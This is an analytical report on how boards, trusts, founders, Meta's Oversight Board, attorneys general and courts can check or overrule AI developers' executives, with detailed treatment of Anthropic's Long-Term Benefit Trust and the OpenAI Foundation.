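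Two cases can show that the right to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use within days, but not how often that happens. Boards of large companies replace chief executives every year, mostly without a revolt, and the uneventful replacements attract much less attention. OpenAI's directors also faced an unusual combination of problems: a popular leader, a pending share sale, and a rich partner willing to hire everyone at once. A board that acts after a public disaster, with a respected successor ready, would have a much better chance of making its decision last.

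Boards' legal power to dismiss a chief executive also differs between developers. Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, although the LTBT can't do so itself. SpaceX's board seems to have no such power over Elon Musk. Anthropic's power is untested, and the OpenAI case is a reason not to assume that it would work, but doesn't show that it would fail. A dismissal can usually wait a few weeks, unlike the withdrawal of a dangerous model. Directors could use that time to brief a successor, talk to the main investors and decide which facts they can publish, which would avoid most of the mistakes that OpenAI's board made.

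### Smaller sanctions

A board can punish an executive without dismissing them. It could suspend a chief executive on full pay while an outside firm investigates, but this gives the executive several weeks to organize support. A suspension would have met most of WilmerHale's objections to the process at OpenAI.

Directors can also cut an executive's pay, usually by reducing a bonus or next year's grant of shares. If they cut the basic salary, the contract may allow the executive to resign and collect severance. A pay cut would have put little pressure on Altman in 2023, since he held no equity in OpenAI and drew a small salary.

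Recovering money that the company has already paid, often called a clawback, is harder. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must do it in one situation, when they have to correct a material error in their published accounts. Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, requires them to recover whatever they overpaid executives because of the error, going back three financial years. If a chief executive received a $10 million bonus based on reported revenue, and the correct figure would have earned only $6 million, the company must recover $4 million, even if the chief executive did nothing wrong.

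The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so shares that an executive earns just by staying in the job are exempt. More importantly, it applies only when the company's accounts were wrong. It wouldn't require the company to recover any pay from a chief executive who hid a failed safety test from the board, even if criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital. A board that wants the power to cut pay for such conduct has to write it into pay contracts in advance, for example by making executives forfeit unearned shares if they withhold safety information from directors.

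Removing some of an executive's duties addresses the problem more directly than dismissal. If a chief executive has released models carelessly, the board can give release decisions to someone else and leave the rest of the job alone. This is also less humiliating and less likely to start a revolt, but the executive still has to accept it. OpenAI's directors tried a version of it with Brockman on November 17, 2023, when they removed him as chairman and asked him to remain as president, but he resigned within hours.

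## Bodies that appoint and remove the board: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

If directors won't overrule or discipline an executive, someone else may be able to replace the directors. In most companies, the shareholders hold this power. At Anthropic, it belongs mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and at OpenAI, it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. The power only changes who sits on the board. The new directors then decide whether to reverse anything, for example by withdrawing a model or canceling a contract.

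Replacing directors takes longer than a board vote, but it can help when the board can't correct a bad decision because its directors approved it or are too close to the chief executive to question him. Directors may also listen earlier to a body that can remove them. The LTBT and the Foundation have both chosen directors, but neither appears to have removed one over an executive's decision, so that use of their power is untested.

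### How Anthropic built its trust

Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021, but the committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic asked law professors and outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), some of those lawyers later described the result as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance."

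In 2023, at the close of a funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the new trust. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority of the board within four years at most. In May 2024 the trust elected one of five directors, and it was due to elect three by that November. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that checks matter more once its products affect everyone else. The slow start also left time to fix mistakes.

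Legally, the LTBT is a *purpose trust*. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue trustees that neglect their interests. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so its documents have to name someone else who can sue. The LTBT has the same aim as Anthropic, and its trust agreement gives the right to sue to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This arrangement is odd because the trust exists partly to resist pressure from the company and its shareholders.

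Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Under the public rules, the company therefore has no formal say in who joins now, but the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026 and may contain more rules.

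Shah still chaired the trust that month, according to KSL. Newer trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic announced both appointments, and in Cuéllar's case stressed his knowledge of law and international affairs.

The trustees are distinguished people, but not AI specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The lack of AI expertise may be fine for choosing directors, which mostly takes good judgment of people, but it is a bigger handicap when trustees must judge whether the directors got a technical safety decision wrong. Christiano, the best-known alignment researcher among the first trustees, left the trust in 2024.

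The trust's Class T stock entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which is based on the charter as it stood before the listing, gives the examples of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model and a majority of the shares changing hands. An earlier version of the charter set the notice period for such a share sale at five calendar days, which is very little time to replace a board.

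That list of examples doesn't include launching a model or starting a training run. To learn about those decisions, the trustees depend on the Risk Reports they are due under Anthropic's safety policy and on whatever directors and executives choose to tell them.

### Five classes of stock and seven directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The company had prepared a new share structure for the listing, which Anthropic described in its prospectus:

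| Class | Holder | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors |

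Only Class A was for sale, and only Classes A and N carry a right to the company's profits. Classes F and T each consist of a single share.

The prospectus says that the trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors, but there is an important exception. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

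Daniela Amodei, a founder and the president of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, already sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company," meaning one where a single holder can choose most of the board. KSL notes that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power therefore lets an executive help decide on the trust's fourth director.

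So the trust and the founders can each fill three seats, but neither can fill the seventh alone. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the trust's share at four of seven, which is right only if the committee agrees to the trust's nominee for the seventh seat.

The trust has no direct power over executives either. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus gives the trust only the authority to elect and remove Class T directors. The trust can't remove the Amodeis from the board, because it doesn't elect them. Only a majority of the directors can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, so the trustees would need a board willing to dismiss him.

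### From a trustee's worry to a board vote

Suppose Anthropic's executives decide on February 1 to let thousands of agents built on a new AI model work inside the company with few restrictions. The directors see no problem, but the trustees would object if they knew. This example uses Anthropic's actual rules with invented dates.

1. **The trustees learn of the decision.** The next Risk Report has to discuss it and arrives on April 15. More than ten weeks have gone by, and management wrote the report.
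2. **They work out what is wrong.** They question directors and executives, and may request an outside review of the report. Three weeks later, on May 6, they are convinced.
3. **They find new directors.** They need three people without conflicts of interest who understand the problem and can start at once. By June 3 they have them.
4. **They replace the three directors they elected.** This could take an afternoon, since the trust votes its one share as a unit.
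5. **The new directors study the decision.** They know less about the company than the people they replaced. A week passes.
6. **The board votes on June 10.** The motion needs four votes if all seven directors attend.

The whole process takes 129 days, and more than half of that passes before the trustees hear anything, so reporting to them sooner would help much more than speeding up the removal.

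Four weeks may be too short a time to find directors. Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported the seat still empty on October 7. There was no emergency to hurry the search, but a trust that expects to replace directors in a crisis should keep a list of candidates.

The trustees should also remove directors and elect their successors on the same day. If they dismissed their three directors before the successors were ready, the remaining four would be enough for a quorum. Three of those four would be the directors the founders can choose, and they could run the company in the meantime.

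Even if the replacement goes perfectly, the trustees can rely on only three votes. The reversal passes 4–3 if the seventh director sides with them and otherwise fails 3–4. If the seventh seat is empty, the board splits 3–3. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive has an extra vote to break the tie unless he has a conflict of interest. A motion to dismiss him would create a conflict, but the motion would still fail because a tie isn't a majority.

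This was roughly the real position in October 2026. Anthropic's trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. The vacancy weakened the trust more than anyone else, because its directors could lose a tied vote.

The trustees also can't tell the new directors how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to make up their own minds. The trustees can pick people who share their concerns, but those people may decide that the executives were right once they have seen the confidential evidence. That would be reasonable, since the trustees had less information when they acted.

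Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is skeptical of the trust for similar reasons. He told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, "and they may not be able to remove a majority." If the trust ever corrects a decision, it will more likely do so by telling its directors that it is unhappy and giving them a chance to act than by removing them.

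### How the founders could end the trust

The trustees also have to consider that the founders and other shareholders might abolish the trust. Anthropic planned for this from the start. It called the trust an experiment in 2023, and wanted a way to change it without the trustees' consent if the design turned out badly. Published accounts of what this would take differ, mainly because the rules have changed:

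| Version | What it takes to change or end the trust's power |
| --- | --- |
| Company statement, 2023 | Large majorities of shareholders, which rise as the trust gains power |
| Charter of March 2025 | 85% of the voting stock; or 75% of the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| Charter of September 2026 | The trust's own consent and a large majority of several share classes |
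| Reported after the listing | All seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders who can vote |

The 2025 text is hard to interpret, and some readers think it also required the trust's consent. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such rule had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Because the charter and the trust agreement are separate documents, a trust that looks safe in one could still be vulnerable in the other.

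The last row, which NPR reported two days after trading began, is the best guide to the current position. The threshold for the founders has risen slightly. Financial Express lists almost equal shareholdings for the seven founders, about 241 to 245 million shares each, so reaching 75% of the founders' shares would have taken six of them. Now all seven must agree. The threshold for other investors seems to have fallen, because a simple majority has replaced several separate, larger majorities.

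NPR's account leaves unclear whether the founders' special 50.1% counts toward that majority. If it did, the seven founders could end the trust on their own by voting together. Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, both describe the founders as acting together with the employees, which suggests that the founders would need extra votes. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of stock, only about 13% of the company's value after its first day of trading. If their support can decide the matter, it is probably because of the Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters.

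Tallarita described a possible case to NPR in which the trustees want to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, and the founders and employees join forces to "neutralize their control rights." Anthropic's employees would have a strong financial motive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If the delay cut the share price by 10%, Anthropic's employees would lose about $23 billion in total.

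The trustees have two defenses. A shareholder vote at a listed company normally takes weeks to organize, and the board could act in that time. Each of the seven founders also has a veto, so the trust survives if the trustees can persuade one of them. Requiring unanimity seems like a good choice, because a safety dispute serious enough to provoke an attack on the trust would probably divide the founders too.

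Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once most of the founders have left and their Class F share is gone. But KSL reports that the board will at that point split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule for such boards, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The trust would have more influence over who joins the board, but if Anthropic's charter makes no exception for Class T directors, it could then have to wait up to three years to replace one who had merely made a bad decision.

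### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation has wider formal powers than Anthropic's trust. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, its board has the sole power to appoint the directors of the for-profit company (the PBC) and can also remove them. It exercises these powers through Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. No founder holds reserved seats, and no committee of the PBC has to consent.

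The memorandum uses the word "sole" for appointing directors but not for removing them, so other shareholders might also have some right to remove directors. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The Foundation is also better protected than Anthropic's trust. Paragraph 7 requires its written approval before the PBC can take any of these steps:

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines
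- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or, with narrow exceptions, other shares that can vote for directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

These are prior approvals, and they don't let the Foundation reverse a release. They stop investors from diluting or removing its control over the board, as Anthropic's founders and shareholders can do to the LTBT. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, or a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors.

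But the Foundation's board and the PBC's board have almost entirely the same members. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both. If the PBC's directors approved a release that turned out to be dangerous, the Foundation's board could remove them, but most of its members would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. Directors who regretted the release could reverse it through the PBC's board without removing anyone, and those who still supported it would have no reason to use the Foundation's power.

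The overlap solves the information problem that Anthropic's trustees have. A Foundation director who also sits on the PBC's board reads the same papers at the same time as the rest of that board, instead of waiting ten weeks for a report. OpenAI's arrangement therefore gives its overseers more information than Anthropic's but much less distance from the decisions. Distance is probably harder to add later, because the LTBT could get faster reports through a policy change, while the Foundation would need different directors.

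It has made a small start. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation one year from the October 2025 restructuring to have at least one more director, besides its safety committee chair Zico Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, filled that place when he joined in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

Two directors can't remove anybody on their own. On a Foundation board of nine, for example, they would need the votes of three colleagues who also sit on the PBC's board. They can still put the question on the record, and the others would find it awkward to overrule the only two directors who had no part in the original decision.

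Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, covering the separate duties they owe to each organization. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the company helps teach its overseers what they owe the nonprofit. Training can remind directors that the mission comes before investors' returns, but it can't make them independent reviewers of a launch they recently approved.

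The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do, so no higher body can replace them. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on such bodies whose author argues that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023." He thinks OpenAI's old board set back its own cause, because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left.

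His account of who left is accurate, and it shows that a failed correction can leave overseers weaker than before. It is less convincing as a case against having guardians at all, because it relies heavily on one episode, for which the directors had prepared badly, and a company without guardians would have had nobody to attempt a correction. The point about constraints is more convincing. A trustee or nonprofit director who does nothing for years faces almost no consequences, and the public cannot vote them out at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

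### Founders who can replace the board

At Meta and SpaceX, the executive whose decisions might need correcting can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of its votes. If Meta's directors withdrew a model against his wishes, he could elect a different board and release the model again. Musk can do the same at SpaceX through his Class B shares. The directors of these companies can advise, delay and resign in protest, but they can't make a correction last if the founder opposes it.

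Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of the company's votes between them through shares with ten votes each. They could replace a board that refused to overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind under him. That makes Page and Brin a potential check on Alphabet's executives, somewhat like a trust with two trustees who own a great deal of stock. However, they have no duty to use their votes for safety, and Brin has gone back to working on the company's AI models.

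Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's shares with those of Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. The closest match for the LTBT is the family trust at the New York Times, which holds most of a special class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors. This arrangement is meant to protect the paper's independence. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family also has money in the company.

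Anthropic's founders are harder to classify because power is shared among several people but hardly extends beyond the management. The Founder LLC directs the Class F share by majority vote, so four of the seven founders are enough, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Unlike Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei therefore can't replace a director on his own. He needs the support of three of the other six founders, who include his sister and have all worked with him for years.

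### Whether founders should have the last word

The case for founder control is that someone must be able to refuse investors' demands. A publicly traded company comes under pressure to release products on time, and ordinary shareholders can replace directors who hold a model back for too long. Founders with most of the votes can ignore those shareholders. The prospectus calls Anthropic's seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and they have some record to support this, having left OpenAI together in 2020 and stayed together since.

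Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped Anthropic delay the release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, for several months in 2026. He added that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time, so the delay hurt them less than it would hurt a company that was falling behind. The executives themselves wanted the delay, so it wasn't a correction. It is evidence that founder control can protect a cautious decision from market pressure, but it doesn't show what would happen if the founders wanted a quick release.

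Founders can also protect a company from its trustees, who may misjudge a technical question, drift from their purpose or stop paying attention. Someone should be able to step in when that happens, and the seven founders, who know the company well, are a more sensible choice than the stock market.

However, founders who run the company are the people whose decisions most need checking. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold the two top jobs, sit on the board and have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC. NPR puts each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but a falling share price would still hurt their employees and reduce what they can donate.

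Founders who can't lose a vote may also ignore useful warnings. Reuters points to Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety. Shareholders had tried for years to raise such issues at its annual meetings, but the company resisted, and their proposals could not pass without Zuckerberg's support. A board that outside investors could replace might have dealt with the problem earlier, though investors might equally have pushed for more growth.

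The argument for founders is therefore weaker when the danger comes from their own judgment than when it comes from investors. Anthropic created the trust mainly for extreme events, in which either could be the problem. The trust would be a better check on the founders if it could fill the seventh seat without a committee that includes one of them. The founders could still end the trust if it went badly wrong, but only openly and with all seven in agreement.

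## A standing body for review after the event: Meta's Oversight Board

The boards, committees and trusts that can overrule AI executives work mostly in private, so outsiders can study few of their decisions. Meta's Oversight Board has published more than 200 rulings on decisions Meta had already made about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta has promised to obey the rulings. The Board has no power over how Meta trains or releases AI models, but it has the longest public record of an outside body correcting a large technology company after the fact.

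Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data and an outcry over the platform's role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board has 20 members from around the world, including law professors (Oversight Board, 2026). They aren't directors of Meta, and they can't dismiss anyone who works there.

### From a deleted post to a ruling

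Suppose Facebook removes a journalist's video of a police beating. Under the June 2025 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), she can challenge the removal like this:

1. She appeals to Meta. If she loses, she has 15 days to take the case to the Board. A user who reported a post that Meta left up can do the same, and Meta can refer cases it finds significant and difficult.
2. A committee of Board members decides by majority vote whether to take the case, normally within 90 days. It turns down nearly all appeals.
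3. Five members form a panel, at least one of them from the region the post mainly affects. They get the journalist's statement and Meta's reasons, and can put questions to Meta and outside experts.
4. The panel votes in private, and nobody may abstain. The full Board reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel. The target is a published decision within 90 days of announcing the case.
5. Meta has seven days to restore the video, unless that would break the law. It also looks for identical posts in a similar context and applies the ruling to them if it has the technical means.
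6. The panel can add recommendations, such as a clearer rule on graphic violence. Meta doesn't have to accept them, but it must answer in public within 60 days.

Even if everyone keeps to these limits, the video could come back 187 days after the journalist appealed to the Board, which is slow for news. In June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings in Haifa. According to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war*, the Board ruled that Meta should have given the Haifa video a "High Risk AI" label, but not until March 10, 2026, after a new war with Iran had started.

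The Board also has a fast track that takes between 48 hours and 30 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. But Meta has to refer the case as urgent or consent to the faster procedure, so it can keep the review of its own decision on the slow track.

### What Meta has done with the rulings

Kenji Yoshino, a law professor at New York University and a Board member, says Meta has always obeyed the Board's binding rulings. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), he recalls a ruling against a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Board members feared he would respond by banning Facebook from the country. Meta took the video down anyway, but it did not follow the Board's recommendation in the same case to suspend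 his accounts for six months.

The Board often overturns Meta's original decisions, and did so in about 90% of the cases it decided in 2023. It picks a tiny number of cases and looks for doubtful ones, so this figure doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall. Some cases are "summary decisions," in which Meta has already admitted its mistake. Yoshino says many of the binding rulings corrected obvious errors that nobody at Meta had looked at properly.

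He thinks the recommendations have mattered more. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board had made 317 of them since 2021, and 74% were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does." This count is generous, since work in progress may never be finished and the Board can't take credit for what Meta was already doing. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025.

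Some of the effects are measurable. Meta used to remove many posts that contained the Arabic word "shaheed," loosely "martyr," near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that after Meta adopted most of the Board's advice on the word, the number of daily posts that used it and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. A ruling on one post would be very unlikely to cause such an increase.

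But errors have continued. In October 2026 the Board criticized Meta for removing posts linked to the American "No Kings" protests and to Brazil's election (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Meta blamed technical glitches.

### Donald Trump's account

The Board's most famous case came in its first months. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and referred its decision to the Board on January 21. The procedure was much the same as now, with a five-member panel, a 90-day target and seven days to comply, according to Fortune (2021). The Board ruled on May 5, 104 days after the referral.

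The Board upheld Trump's suspension because he had praised people who were taking part in the violence. But it rejected the open-ended length because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. The Board could have set a length itself, but it gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty that followed published rules, much as an appeal court sends a case back to a lower court.

In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years, counted from January 7, and published rules for public figures who post during unrest. It restored the accounts in early 2023. So the Board made executives explain their decision and write a rule, but the executives still chose the penalty. Trump stayed suspended throughout the review, because a company's decision normally stands until the Board rules. Leaving the decision in force did little harm to Facebook's users in this case, but it would be a serious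 flaw if the decision under review were the release of a dangerous model.

The case also showed how much the Board depends on Meta for information. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including questions about how its design had spread Trump's posts. The Board later complained publicly about how little Facebook had told it about cross-check, a program that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Under the current bylaws, Meta can still decline a request if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information. OpenAI's former directors also lacked complete information, although they had a legal right to demand it.

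### The decision the Board couldn't reverse

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program in the United States, replaced it with notes written by users, and loosened the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship." In April the Board rebuked Meta for making the changes "hastily," according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The Board had no power to cancel them.

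Users can appeal to the Board about a post, but no one can appeal to it about a policy. Meta can ask the Board for an opinion on a planned policy, but it doesn't have to ask or follow the answer. The Board can also find that a rule violates international human rights law, but that finding binds Meta only on the post in question and on any identical posts Meta can locate. Meta's directors could have reversed the changes, but Zuckerberg controls enough votes to replace them.

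For anyone who wants to copy the Board, the most important limit is that a body with the same powers over an AI developer could order the developer to change one chatbot answer but could only advise it to withdraw the model.

### Who pays

Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already paid in. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and can't lose their seats over a ruling. Meta would need the consent of two-thirds of the members to remove an authority it has given them. Meta chooses the trustees, who formally appoint new members, but the Board picks the candidates.

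These protections don't oblige Meta to keep paying. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In the spring of 2026 it considered abandoning the Board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, which cites the newsletter Platformer. In May Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. At the earlier rate, that money would last about five months, so the Board presumably has savings or will have to shrink. Members probably think about the next renewal when they criticize Meta, even if no single ruling can cost them money.

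### The Board and AI

More of the Board's cases now involve AI, but the Board still reviews it as content. In September 2026 it issued two rulings on deepfakes and called Meta's rules on them inadequate. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, notes that Meta had not agreed to many of the Board's earlier recommendations on labeling AI content.

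The Board has also begun to look beyond Meta. In July it published research suggesting that leading AI models might restrict free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes this as an attempt to extend the Board's influence to other companies. On October 1 the Board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). Neither publication gives the Board authority over an AI developer, and outside Meta it can only try to persuade.

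Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, make the fullest case for a similar body at AI developers. Both sit on the Board, so they have a stake in the reputation of this kind of body. They want irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members whom the company can remove only for cause, published reasons, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but object that it works in "near-total opacity." The trust can replace directors, which the Oversight Board can't do at Meta, but it doesn't publish reasoned opinions on particular decisions.

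### What a reviewer of AI decisions would need

Such a body would first need a defined list of decisions to review. Meta's users can appeal because they know when the company deletes their posts, but nobody outside an AI developer knows when it has restarted a risky evaluation. A developer could instead agree to send the reviewer every release above a set level of danger, every restart after a serious incident and every exception to its safety framework. Employees should be able to refer cases too. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests both reviewing releases and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers.

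The reviewer would also need the right to see records without the company deciding which ones are relevant. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, deliver it late or bury the important parts in long documents. They advise checking management's account against other sources, such as internal auditors and trusted employees.

A board overseeing an AI developer would need much shorter deadlines than Meta's. If an OpenAI employee had filed a case on May 26, 2026, about when the agents got internet access, the Oversight Board's standard limits would have given the company until November 29 to comply, months after the attack on Hugging Face. On the 30-day track, with a week to comply, the deadline would have been July 2, nine days before the break-in. But OpenAI would have had to agree to the fast track, and its staff didn't yet see an emergency. The board should therefore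 decide for itself which cases are urgent, and be able to pause the activity while it deliberates.

A contract could make the rulings binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that even then the reviewer can't physically force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. If the penalty were $10 million and a delay would cost $500 million in sales, a company might pay the penalty. To deter this, the penalty has to grow with what the company gains from disobeying.

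A reviewer's funding is easier to protect if several developers share the reviewer, because no single company could cut off all the money. Schuett and colleagues add that an external board serving several companies could develop more expertise. However, rivals would have to trust it with their secrets, and a dissatisfied developer could still leave when its contract ended.

Weaker bodies have a poor record. Google closed an AI ethics council in 2019, a week after announcing it, amid protests over its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. The resignations embarrassed Axon but left its ethics board with only two members.

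### Whether the model fits

The main objection is that decisions about training and release are fewer, faster and more secret than decisions about posts. Having fewer decisions is partly an advantage, because a reviewer could examine every major release instead of picking a few cases out of millions. But restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while withdrawing a flagship model could cost a developer billions. Meta's perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey such an expensive order.

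Money and staff can partly solve the problem of speed. Schuett and colleagues note that none of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work. A board reviewing AI decisions probably would, and its members would also need technical knowledge. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the discussion with Yoshino, observed that it is easy to see why a post urging people to kill themselves should come down, but much harder to find people with the expertise and time to judge what an AI developer should build.

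Secrecy is a harder problem because the Oversight Board earns trust by publishing its reasons, while an AI reviewer that explained how a model helps with biological weapons would spread dangerous information. The reviewer could publish the question, its decision and the company's response, and keep the technical evidence confidential. OpenAI's SSC hasn't published even that much about the two delays it requested.

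Developers may also see no reason to set up such a board voluntarily. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook, says other platforms considered copying it but decided they didn't need one because their reputations weren't bad enough. Yoshino expects AI companies, too, to act only after a large crisis. OpenAI has responded to the Hugging Face attack by bringing in more outside assessors, who can report problems but can't order the company to fix them.

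Outside pressure is growing but not well coordinated. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from July to October 2026, one of them signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies. All four treat independent oversight as essential, but their organizers worked separately and few people signed more than one. Two of the letters concern outside evaluation, which could give a reviewer evidence but wouldn't create a body with the power to act on it.

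The duty to respond to a reviewer's recommendations is probably the easiest part of Meta's approach to copy. A developer could promise to publish a reply to each one within 60 days, or within a week when an AI model is already in use. Executives would have less reason to refuse this because they would keep the final decision, and directors would get a list of the warnings that management had rejected.

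## Attorneys general, courts and shareholders

An AI developer must comply with subpoenas and court orders, even if it has declined to set up an outside reviewer. If a board leaves a bad decision in place, state attorneys general, donors and the company's shareholders may be able to challenge it in court. Judges can order remedies that no safety committee or trust can, such as canceling a completed transaction, but they seldom use the drastic ones. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have so far changed more at OpenAI by negotiating than anyone has by suing.

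| Who acts | What they usually have to show | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general, as supervisor of charities | Directors misused a charity's assets or neglected its purpose | Negotiated undertaking, injunction, unwinding a transaction, removal of directors |
| Attorney general, under general law | The company deceived consumers or endangered the public | Injunction, civil penalties |
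| Donor | A charity's leaders broke the terms of a gift | Injunction, unwinding, return of gains |
| Shareholder, on the company's behalf | Directors or officers breached a duty to the company | Damages paid to the company |
| Shareholder of a PBC | Directors failed to balance the interests they must weigh | Injunction |

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Unwinding a transaction means canceling it and returning the parties to their earlier positions as far as possible. An undertaking is a binding promise a company makes to settle or avoid a dispute.

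### Supervising a charity for its beneficiaries

A charity has no owners, so nobody has a financial reason to sue its directors when they neglect its purpose. State law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing that purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets, including those of Delaware nonprofits that operate in California. No charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX, so attorneys general can act against them only under laws that apply to companies in general.

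OpenAI's executives planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general began a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The timing helped the attorneys general, because executives had announced their decision but had not carried it out, so nothing had to be undone.

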